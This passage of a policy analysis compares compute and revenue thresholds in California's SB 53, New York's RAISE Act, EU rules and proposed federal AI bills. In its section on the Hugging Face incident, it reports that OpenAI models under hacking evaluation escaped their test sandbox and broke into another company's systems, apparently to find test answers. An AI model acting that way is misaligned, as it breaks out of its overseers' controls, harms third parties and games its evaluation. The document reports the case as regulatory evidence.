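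Even the critics at Cravath want a clear rule. They write that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation, but they do not settle on a measure to replace the number of training operations.

The filter argument justifies catching harmless models much better than it justifies missing dangerous ones. A later test can release a harmless model, at some cost to the developer, but a dangerous model that the filter misses gets no later test. A filter should therefore be set low and followed by a real examination. The EU's system roughly does this, with a lower threshold, a right of rebuttal and a power to designate models below the threshold. In California and New York, the 10^26 threshold is part of the legal definition itself, and no official can bring in a model below it. McCandlish's disclosure is therefore a more serious problem for the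 states than for the EU.

### Other ways to draw the line

A developer can estimate training compute before training, and an outsider with access to the developer's records can check it afterwards. A replacement would need to keep both of these practical advantages.

| Measure | Can the developer predict it before training? | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of training compute | Yes, fairly closely | Yes, from chip records and bills, though counting rules differ |
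| Capability tests | Only roughly | Yes, with deep access to the model, but results depend on the method |
| Share of the largest training run | Only if a regulator publishes the figure | Only if every leading developer reports its total |
| Compute adjusted for efficiency | Yes, if the adjustment is fixed in advance | The operations, yes; the adjustment is a matter of judgement |
| Developer's total compute | Yes, from its yearly budget | The total, yes; what each part was for is harder to check |

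Capability tests come closest to measuring what the laws are meant to regulate. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. Sexton also favours a capability-based definition. Such a definition would start covering an efficient Claude model and stop covering an outdated Mistral one.

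But it is much easier for a test to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Small changes in a prompt can alter the result, and the model may have seen the questions during training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that outside testers need far more access than someone checking a compute total, and that developers have been reluctant to give that access. If the law relied on tests, a company planning a training run also could not be sure whether the law would apply to it. These problems are better reasons to use tests as a second stage than to do without them.

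Pre-training loss is a possible compromise because developers can forecast it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and hold to them until they can monitor their models better. He proposed this as a way to slow development rather than as a legal definition, but a law could use the same measure. The main drawback, as Kaplan's figures show, is that a limit on loss would miss everything reinforcement learning adds. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so their numbers are not comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could also cheat, for instance by building a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would be worse at predicting ordinary text but not much less useful.

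A threshold set relative to the largest models would rise automatically as the largest training runs grow. A law might cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, so the threshold today would be about 5 × 10^25, low enough to include a Claude model at 9 × 10^25. A relative threshold would also keep the number of covered models manageable. In Epoch's median scenario, developers release only 11 notable models a year in that range by 2030, although 235 models exceed 10^26 by then.

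The weakness is that one company's decision changes every other company's duties. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and most of the models covered the day before would no longer be covered, even though none had become safer. The developer might also keep its total secret, and then nobody else could tell what the threshold was.

Adjusting for efficiency would instead bring more models over the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses "effective compute", which adjusts operations for efficiency much as prices are adjusted for inflation. If efficiency triples each year, an operation performed two years after the base year counts as nine. A model trained then with 1.2 × 10^25 operations has an effective total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.9-fold a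 year, however, the same model's total is only about 4.2 × 10^25, and the law does not apply. According to the article, there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment, and companies would have good reason to dispute it.

**Regulating the developer as a whole** would avoid having to assign operations to particular models. Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a starting point in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, though they want to limit AI development rather than decide which companies a safety law covers. They propose a standard definition of the work that makes a company's AI more capable, so that a law or agreement could restrict the compute spent on it. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, because companies will try to relabel such work as something else. The simplest definition would include everything an AI company does, but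 they prefer to leave out some safety research and product development.

A law could use the same total as a threshold, for example by covering any developer that uses more than 5 × 10^26 operations a year for capability work. The technology company in the earlier example, which trained ten models with 8 × 10^25 operations each, would reach 8 × 10^26 and be covered, although none of its models is a frontier model under California law. Experiments would also count, so a company could not lower its total by moving compute from the final run into research. McCandlish made the related suggestion that regulators should look at what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as at single training runs.

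A developer knows its yearly computing budget in advance, and a regulator could check the total against chip purchases and cloud bills. Checking what the company used the chips for would be harder. METR, an independent evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A regulator with legal powers could demand to see such evidence, but the public might still have to trust the regulator's account of it.

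A threshold applied to developers rather than individual models would also miss a small company that distilled a powerful model cheaply or fine-tuned one it had downloaded. To cover that company, lawmakers would still need a test for the model itself.

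## California's first review of its definition, 2026

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". In 2026, the year of the first review, two events raised doubts about those definitions. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

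The department does not appear to have filed its recommendations by early December 2026. The state's list of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a deadline of 1 January 2027 and showed no filing in August.

### What each definition is for

The rules for the review are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, published by Public.Law. Under these rules, "frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are "themselves" at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are well resourced.

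The current definitions serve these purposes only roughly. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier, so the compute threshold excludes models it is meant to cover. Lowering it to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would cover many of them, but also Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is no longer at the frontier. Revenue is also a poor measure of resources because it excludes money from investors.

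In the dispute about fine-tuning, the word "themselves" supports the narrower reading of SB 53, under which a company that adapts someone else's model counts only its own operations. A retailer that adapts a frontier model for customer service is not itself at the frontier of AI development, however much compute the original developer used. The department could recommend that the Legislature write the narrower reading into the definition.

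### The five factors

In making its recommendations, the department must take into account:

1. similar thresholds in international standards, or in federal law, guidance or regulations, for managing catastrophic risk
2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. how far a developer can tell, before it starts training or deploying a model, whether the law will apply to it
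4. how complicated it is to work out whether a developer or model is covered
5. whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

For the last three, the department should aim for definitions that allow earlier and simpler answers and that outsiders can check.

None of the five factors concerns how well a definition identifies dangerous models. The department can still consider danger, because it must assess evidence relevant to the law's purposes, which include managing catastrophic risk. But three of the factors explicitly favor a measure that can be applied early, is simple and is easy to check, and these are the traditional arguments for using compute. A proposal for a capability test would therefore start at a disadvantage, even if the test measured risk better.

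The first factor has the strongest wording. The department "shall align" its recommendations with a definition in federal law or regulation, if that definition is consistent with SB 53's purposes. In early December 2026, there was little in federal law or regulation to align with. Commerce had repealed its export control on model weights in November. Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), but none had become law.

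The duty to align does not cover the EU's threshold. An EU regulation may not even be an "international standard", a phrase that more naturally describes the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The department could still treat 10^25 as useful evidence, particularly because the largest Californian developers already have to calculate their compute totals for the European Commission. The factor does not mention other states' laws, although a change to California's definition would end its agreement with New York and Illinois.

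### Where the factors conflict

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations in spring 2027. Under the current definition, the company knows as soon as the plan is final that the model will not be a frontier model.

If the Legislature replaced the 10^26-operation threshold with a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws as well as a human expert, the new definition would cover the company's model if it passed, as it probably should. But the company could not be sure of the result until it had a model to test. It would have to either prepare a safety framework it might not need or risk a delay at the end of training while it wrote one. The result could also change after release if someone found a better way to use the model.

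Combining compute with testing would preserve some of the early warning. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested using compute as a first filter. The Legislature could set that filter at 10^25 operations and require a capability test of every model above it. Developers below the filter would know in advance that the law did not apply to them. The company with 6 × 10^25 operations would know that it had to run the test, but not the result. This approach does better than a pure capability test on the third factor. It does worse than a compute threshold on the fourth because the company has to go through two steps.

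Someone trustworthy would also have to check the capability tests. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would assess AI models for safety risks. These bodies could make capability tests much easier for outsiders to verify. But the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants, so the department's first report is due before any such body can be certified.

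Compute is also weak on the fifth factor. SB 53 does not give the public access to a developer's chip records or cloud bills, or require the developer to publish its total training compute. Outsiders therefore have to guess, as Epoch AI did with Claude Opus 4. The existing threshold, or one set at any other level, would be much easier to verify if developers had to give the state their totals and the calculations behind them.

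Revenue is simple to measure and, for a listed company, easy to verify. Listed companies now include Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Revenue is less useful for early notice. For example, a company might have revenue of $300 million in 2025 and start training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in October 2026. If its 2026 revenue comes to $600 million, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, perhaps a month before it releases the model. The company could forecast this in October but could not be certain.

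A threshold tied to the largest known training run would fit the stated purpose of "frontier model" well but do badly on early notice.

The statute does not rank the factors or explain how to weigh them against each other. The department could reasonably recommend keeping 10^26 because it is simple and predictable, or changing it because it no longer describes the frontier. Only the Legislature can change the number, by passing another law. The department reports its recommendations to legislators, who have no deadline for responding. They can adopt the recommendations, ignore them or amend the definitions without waiting for advice.

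### Public input, up to 1 June

The California Department of Technology collected views through an online form with a section for each of the three definitions. It also announced information sessions on how to respond. It said it would review only responses received before 1 June 2026.

The department told respondents that it might share everything they submitted, along with their names. It does not appear to have done so, and there is no public summary of their proposals. Some companies and campaigners have stated their preferences elsewhere, but those statements do not show whether they used the form or what most respondents wanted.

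The form closed before nearly all of the year's most relevant events. The Hugging Face break-in happened the following month, and McCandlish spoke about Anthropic's training compute six months after the closing date. The department can still consider these events, because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence and sets no cut-off date. But unless it consults again, it will do so without having asked academics, developers or the open-source community for their views on them.

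Later reviews should have more evidence. From January 2027, the same section of the code requires the Attorney General to publish an annual report with anonymised information about warnings from employees of frontier developers. These reports may show how well the law works at the companies it covers, but they can't reveal much about companies below the threshold, because the scheme doesn't cover their employees.

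### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one stronger model that was not yet released escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to look for the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

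OpenAI is the kind of company SB 53 was written for. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and it is widely assumed to have trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. That would make it a large frontier developer. The gap was in the duty to report incidents. That duty covers only a "critical safety incident", a term with four meanings in the law:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did it fit the Hugging Face break-in? |
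|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. The models attacked another company, and there were no reports of injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. The harm was nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Only partly. OpenAI lost control of the models, but nobody was hurt |
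| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

KQED attributes the gap to the harm requirement and the exclusion of safety tests. Legislators added the harm requirement, the clearer of the two causes, to some categories late in the bill's passage, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. Without its wording on death and injury, the loss-of-control category would have fit the incident well.

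The exclusion for tests appears only in the category on deception, and it covers only evaluations designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not to find out whether the models would evade the company's own controls, so the exclusion may not have applied. But the category also requires the model to have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer, and exploiting a flaw in a company's software is not obviously deception. OpenAI would therefore have had a good argument for not reporting under this category either.

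Training compute could also have mattered, because each incident category concerns a frontier model. If every model in the break-in had been trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, OpenAI would have had nothing to report even if people had been injured. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so McCandlish's claim that the threshold kept the incident outside regulation remains unproven, but the law's definition of a reportable incident is enough by itself to explain why the incident was not covered.

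The incident is weaker evidence against the three definitions under review than it first appears, because the law probably covered the company but not what happened. Removing the harm requirement would make such an incident reportable for models above 10^26 operations, but it would still go unreported if it involved an efficient model just below the threshold.

OpenAI, which had previously opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but thought there was more work to do.

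### Newsom's September order

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered a second review of the state's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) assigned it to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the Department of Technology. The agency was to consult national experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and recommend possible amendments by 16 November.

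The order listed four subjects: placing independent verifiers inside large frontier developers, having them check companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control. The wider definition was a direct response to events like the Hugging Face break-in. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, including its shutdown requirement.

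Newsom did not ask for a review of the compute or revenue thresholds, although the new duties would depend on them. For example, only large frontier developers would have embedded verifiers. The list was a minimum, so the agency could still consider who should count as a large frontier developer.

### The state report of 18 November

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its outside advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House digital chief; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. Most of the report concerns new duties and powers: mandatory safety standards, independent checks, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

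Judging by the response from AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, the report also proposes changing the revenue test. In a statement reproduced in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI agreed that "significant investment in AI R&D should suffice" to make a company a large frontier developer, regardless of its revenue. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the report calls for fixing the scope of existing state laws.

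There is less evidence of a change to the compute threshold. Neither AVERI's statement nor the state's official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), mentions a replacement for 10^26. The summary does refer to baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, this means the standards would apply regardless of the threshold, including to thousands of small firms. Since Newsom's order was about frontier developers, the phrase is more likely loose wording for the companies the law already covers, but a bill would have to make that clear.

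Research spending would be a better sign of resources than revenue for companies that the current test misclassifies. For example, a start-up might have trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, earn $50 million a year and spend $2 billion a year on AI research. If that spending qualified it as a large frontier developer, it would have the full set of duties instead of only the basic ones.

The change matters most for models that a company uses mainly for its own research. Only large frontier developers must report to the state the catastrophic risks of using models internally. But a laboratory that keeps its best model private and uses it to develop the next one may have very little revenue. The revenue test can therefore exempt the companies whose internal use of AI the state would most want to know about. This may be why AVERI mentioned the change alongside the need to monitor AI that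 improves itself.

Falling compute prices should weaken a test based on research spending less than they would have weakened the cost tests in SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act. A research budget also includes salaries and experiments, and a company that pays less for each operation may buy more operations.

Research spending would be harder to verify than revenue. The test would affect only companies with revenue of $500 million or less, many of which are private and do not publish accounts. Legislators would also have to define AI research. A software company could argue that most of its engineers build products, while a laboratory with a single model might count all its work as research. AVERI's statement gives no figure for "significant investment".

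The proposal alone would not solve the problem McCandlish described, because a laboratory would still have to meet the compute threshold first. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a year on research but used 8 × 10^25 operations for its best model would still have no duties under SB 53. To cover it, the Legislature would also have to change the definition of a frontier model, which the Department of Technology has yet to report on.

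### Carnegie's assessment

Eight days before the state report, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 co-authors. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to produce evidence that legislators can later use to write better-informed rules. In its account, companies manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, and public bodies check those disclosures.

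Singer and his co-authors say that choosing which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Their summary does not recommend a new compute or revenue figure. But their account of the law favours a lower threshold for the disclosure duties if the main purpose is to gather evidence. If the state misses a frontier model, it learns nothing from the developer, whereas covering a harmless model only creates some paperwork for a company. The argument becomes weaker if California adds embedded verifiers and mandatory standards, since covering a harmless model would then be a much greater burden.

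Several of the writers are close to the policy they assess, so they know the law unusually well but are not detached critics of it. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also worked on the 2025 California report, the source of the "trust but verify" approach. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author, Michael Chen, now works for the Office of Emergency Services.

### What Becerra plans to do

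Newsom presented the November recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). Most of that legislation will go to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January 2027, three days after the Department of Technology's deadline.

Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He said he would move quickly with the Legislature in January to pass safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown powers, and would adjust further where the evidence called for it. Before the election, his campaign had promised in its *Artificial Intelligence* platform to enforce existing rules, close gaps that let companies escape accountability, and strengthen standards as the technology develops. He has not publicly committed to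 a particular compute threshold or to the research-spending test.

The definitions would be hard to change soon, even with the governor's support. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill can take effect immediately, but it needs two-thirds of the votes in each house. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session instead of waiting for the normal legislative calendar.

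The delay affects which number the department should recommend. If training efficiency triples in a year, a threshold chosen in January 2027 to cover models with a particular ability would be three times too high by the time it became law in January 2028.

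## Federal attempts to replace the state thresholds, 2025–2026

Congress could displace the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois with a single statute. Trump has wanted such a national law since 2025, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. The proposed overrides became much narrower over that period. In mid-2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal rules to replace theirs. The three main bills before it in December 2026 would regulate frontier AI nationally and leave stronger state laws in force.

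### The moratorium, the executive order and the courts

The ten-year moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, it would have restricted states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The moratorium would probably have blocked both New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had passed the month before, and California's SB 53.

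Trump then tried to act through the executive branch. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, traces this effort to his July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. His December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

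Trump's order cannot repeal a state law, so it works only if the government wins in court or if states give way to protect their funding. Broadband Breakfast reported in June 2026 that the effort had stalled in the courts, and the task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. States did not give way either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order and signed the rewritten act in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. In March the White House also asked Congress for a light national law that would pre-empt existing and future state AI laws.

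A private lawsuit might matter more. In July, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* described SpaceXAI's challenge to "a California law" as a possible threat to all AI transparency laws. The law is probably AB 2013, not SB 53. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data and has no compute threshold.

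A ruling against AB 2013 would therefore not change the definitions in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But xAI argued, among other things, that California was unconstitutionally compelling it to speak. If a court accepted a broad version of that argument, developers could use it to challenge the requirements in both frontier laws to publish reports and safety frameworks. If those challenges succeeded, the thresholds would remain but trigger fewer duties.

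### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined federal safety rules with an override of state law. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

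The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) follows California's definition of a frontier model, including the 10^26 threshold. Its heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, as in the three states. Unlike the state laws, the draft also excludes companies with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous calendar year from its definition of a frontier developer.

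The override is broader than the federal rules because it would stop states from specifically regulating the development of "any artificial intelligence model", whatever its size. California could not respond to efficient new models by requiring safety frameworks for those trained with 10^25 operations or more. A developer whose best model used 9 × 10^25 operations would have no frontier duties under the federal rules, and states could not impose any on the model's development.

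Parts of SB 53 might remain in force, because the draft preserves state rules on activities "upon or after" deployment. A developer publishes its basic report when it releases a model, so California could argue that this duty concerns deployment. The safety framework would be harder to preserve, because much of it covers deciding before release whether a model is safe enough, which the draft treats as part of development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the override to affect the three frontier laws most, but notes that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment.

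From 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only Congress could adopt them. The Commerce Department could make rules on related matters, such as which changes to a model count as substantial, but not on the 10^26 figure. The director would have to consider how easily a company can tell whether the law applies to it, as in California's review, but would not have to consider whether outsiders can check the answer.

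Both the transparency rules and the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The override would not repeal the state laws, so the states could presumably resume enforcing them once it expired.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described the arrangement as "cooperative federalism" because state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules alongside the Justice Department. However, the states would lose the power to decide which developers had to have a safety framework.

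### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold, though the posted text prints it as "10✖26", evidently a typo. Under the bill, anyone who has trained or begun to train a model that meets the threshold is a frontier developer, whatever their revenue.

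The heavier duties depend on both revenue and spending, added up over the previous 36 months and including affiliates:

- A **large frontier developer** had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A **very large frontier developer** had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

AI development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for the costs. Developers would check their status on the first day of every month. Under SB 53, a fast-growing company can stay in the lower tier until the following January.

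These tests would classify developers quite differently than California's would. The table shows yearly revenue and AI spending, both of which have been steady for three years.

| Developer | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model at 1.5 × 10^26, $40 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending | Basic duties | No duties | Large developer |
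| Laboratory with a model at 2 × 10^26, no revenue and $1 billion in AI spending | Basic duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| Bank with a model at 1.1 × 10^26, $20 billion in revenue and $100 million in AI spending | Large developer | Large developer | Basic duties |
| AI company whose best model is at 9 × 10^25, with $5 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI spending | No duties | No duties | No duties |

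The July bill handles the start-up and the bank best, because AI spending is a better indicator of whether a company is building powerful models than total revenue is. It is still lenient on the laboratory, because a developer needs some revenue to reach the large tier no matter how much it spends. None of the three covers the AI company, which could have one of the best models in the world, and only a lower compute threshold or a different measure would cover it.

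The bill would let an under secretary of commerce raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation. The under secretary would have to review the figures at least every two years, and a new figure could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The bill requires the under secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. As dangerous abilities come to need less compute, a lower threshold would fit this instruction better, but the under secretary could not adopt one. This restriction assures smaller developers that a regulator cannot extend the law to them. Only Congress could do so, whereas the European Commission can move its threshold in either direction.

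The July bill also narrowed the override. According to Transformer, it would block state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, so the narrower wording would protect other state AI laws more than these three. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office said the aim was a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

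Transformer reported that several critics noticed the override would begin before the federal system was ready. The bill gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. In the meantime, California and New York could lose the frameworks they already require.

### The bills of late 2026

In September a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate to make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Signatories included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute.

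By early December the main bills had moved that way. Hashim and colleagues compared three of them, and none would override stronger state laws:

- Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it.
- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

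The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so the center could presumably cap how much a company used. This cap would be in addition to any use of compute to decide which developers the act covers.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill. It would override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

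The table compares all the proposals. A dash means that Hashim and colleagues, or press reports on Anthropic's bill, give no details.

| Proposal | Compute threshold | Revenue or spending test | Who could change the figures | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue for any duties, more than $500 million for the heaviest | Congress, after yearly recommendations | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
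| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | More than 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months, for the two upper tiers | An under secretary of commerce, upwards only | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Anthropic's bill, October | More than 10^25 | – | – | Overrides some laws; wording under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | – | – | – | Leaves stronger laws in place |
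| MONITOR Act | – | – | – | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act draft | – | – | – | Leaves stronger laws in place |

All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and Democrats take control. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and may change the thresholds.

### Would 10^25 reach start-ups?

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, criticized Anthropic's threshold in October. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation, Sacks argued that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones,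 according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

The factor of 100 may be right for the largest training runs, which companies could be keeping secret. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, was about 50 times the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. But compute is no longer a reliable guide to which models lead. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, or less than ten times the threshold, yet some of them advanced the frontier.

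That is the best argument for Anthropic's figure. A threshold of 10^25 would cover an efficient model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which the state laws do not cover. But further gains in efficiency would soon let developers match that model with fewer than 10^25 operations, and the lower threshold would not cover those newer models either.

Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 would not by itself exempt start-ups. A training run of that size cost about $10 million at Clark's 2024 price, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and more will be able to as prices fall. But "most of Silicon Valley" is a great overstatement if the bill counts only a company's own training, because most software companies adapt models that others have trained, and fine-tuning rarely takes close to 10^25 operations. Those companies could be covered if the bill added the original developer's compute to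 theirs. SB 53 leaves unclear whether that compute counts.

The cost to start-ups also depends on the size conditions, which neither report of Sacks's remarks describes. Anthropic said its 2025 proposal for a transparency law "applies only to the largest AI systems and developers", as quoted by CSIS. A similar limit in the new bill would address much of Sacks's objection.

Take a start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earns $20 million a year and spends $60 million a year on AI. If Congress lowered the threshold to 10^25, the start-up's duties would vary with the accompanying test:

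- With no size condition, as in the EU, it would have every duty in the law.
- With California's revenue test, it would publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents.
- With the July FRONTIER Act's test, it would also have only the basic duties, because its spending over three years would be $180 million, far below $1 billion.
- With the Great American AI Act's $50 million minimum, it would have no duties.

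Sacks's warning about costs is therefore convincing only if the bill has no size condition or a very low one. Under California's test, the start-up would mainly have to write a short report on facts it already knows.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. A lower threshold would mainly require it to report on more of its models, but it could require a rival that has stayed below 10^26 to adopt a safety framework for the first time. But the current threshold also benefits Anthropic, which does not have to report on many of its models.

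### When a state accepts a federal standard

Federal rules could also replace some state duties with the states' consent. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses in all three state laws that work like this:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
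2. A developer files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard.
3. The developer meets the state duty by complying with that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

California and New York accept federal standards only for reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois would also accept them for safety frameworks and independent audits.

The Great American AI Act draft shows how the states might disagree about equivalence. It would normally give developers 15 days to report an incident, the same as California, but New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours and might reject the federal standard as too slow. The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that the draft, unlike the state laws, doesn't count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring as an incident. The draft does count loss of control of a frontier model,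 even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in if one of the models was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Accepting a federal standard would not change which companies a state covers. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would still be a frontier developer in California, even if federal law exempted it. A federal threshold of 10^25 would not bring more companies under SB 53. It could influence California's yearly review of its definitions, but the Legislature would still have to pass any change.

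The clauses may also help the state laws survive in court if Congress regulates frontier AI without expressly overriding them. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses weaken the argument that the state laws conflict with federal law, since a developer can satisfy both governments by following the federal rule. The clauses would not protect the state laws from a statute that expressly overrides them, as the Great American AI Act draft and the July FRONTIER Act would have done.
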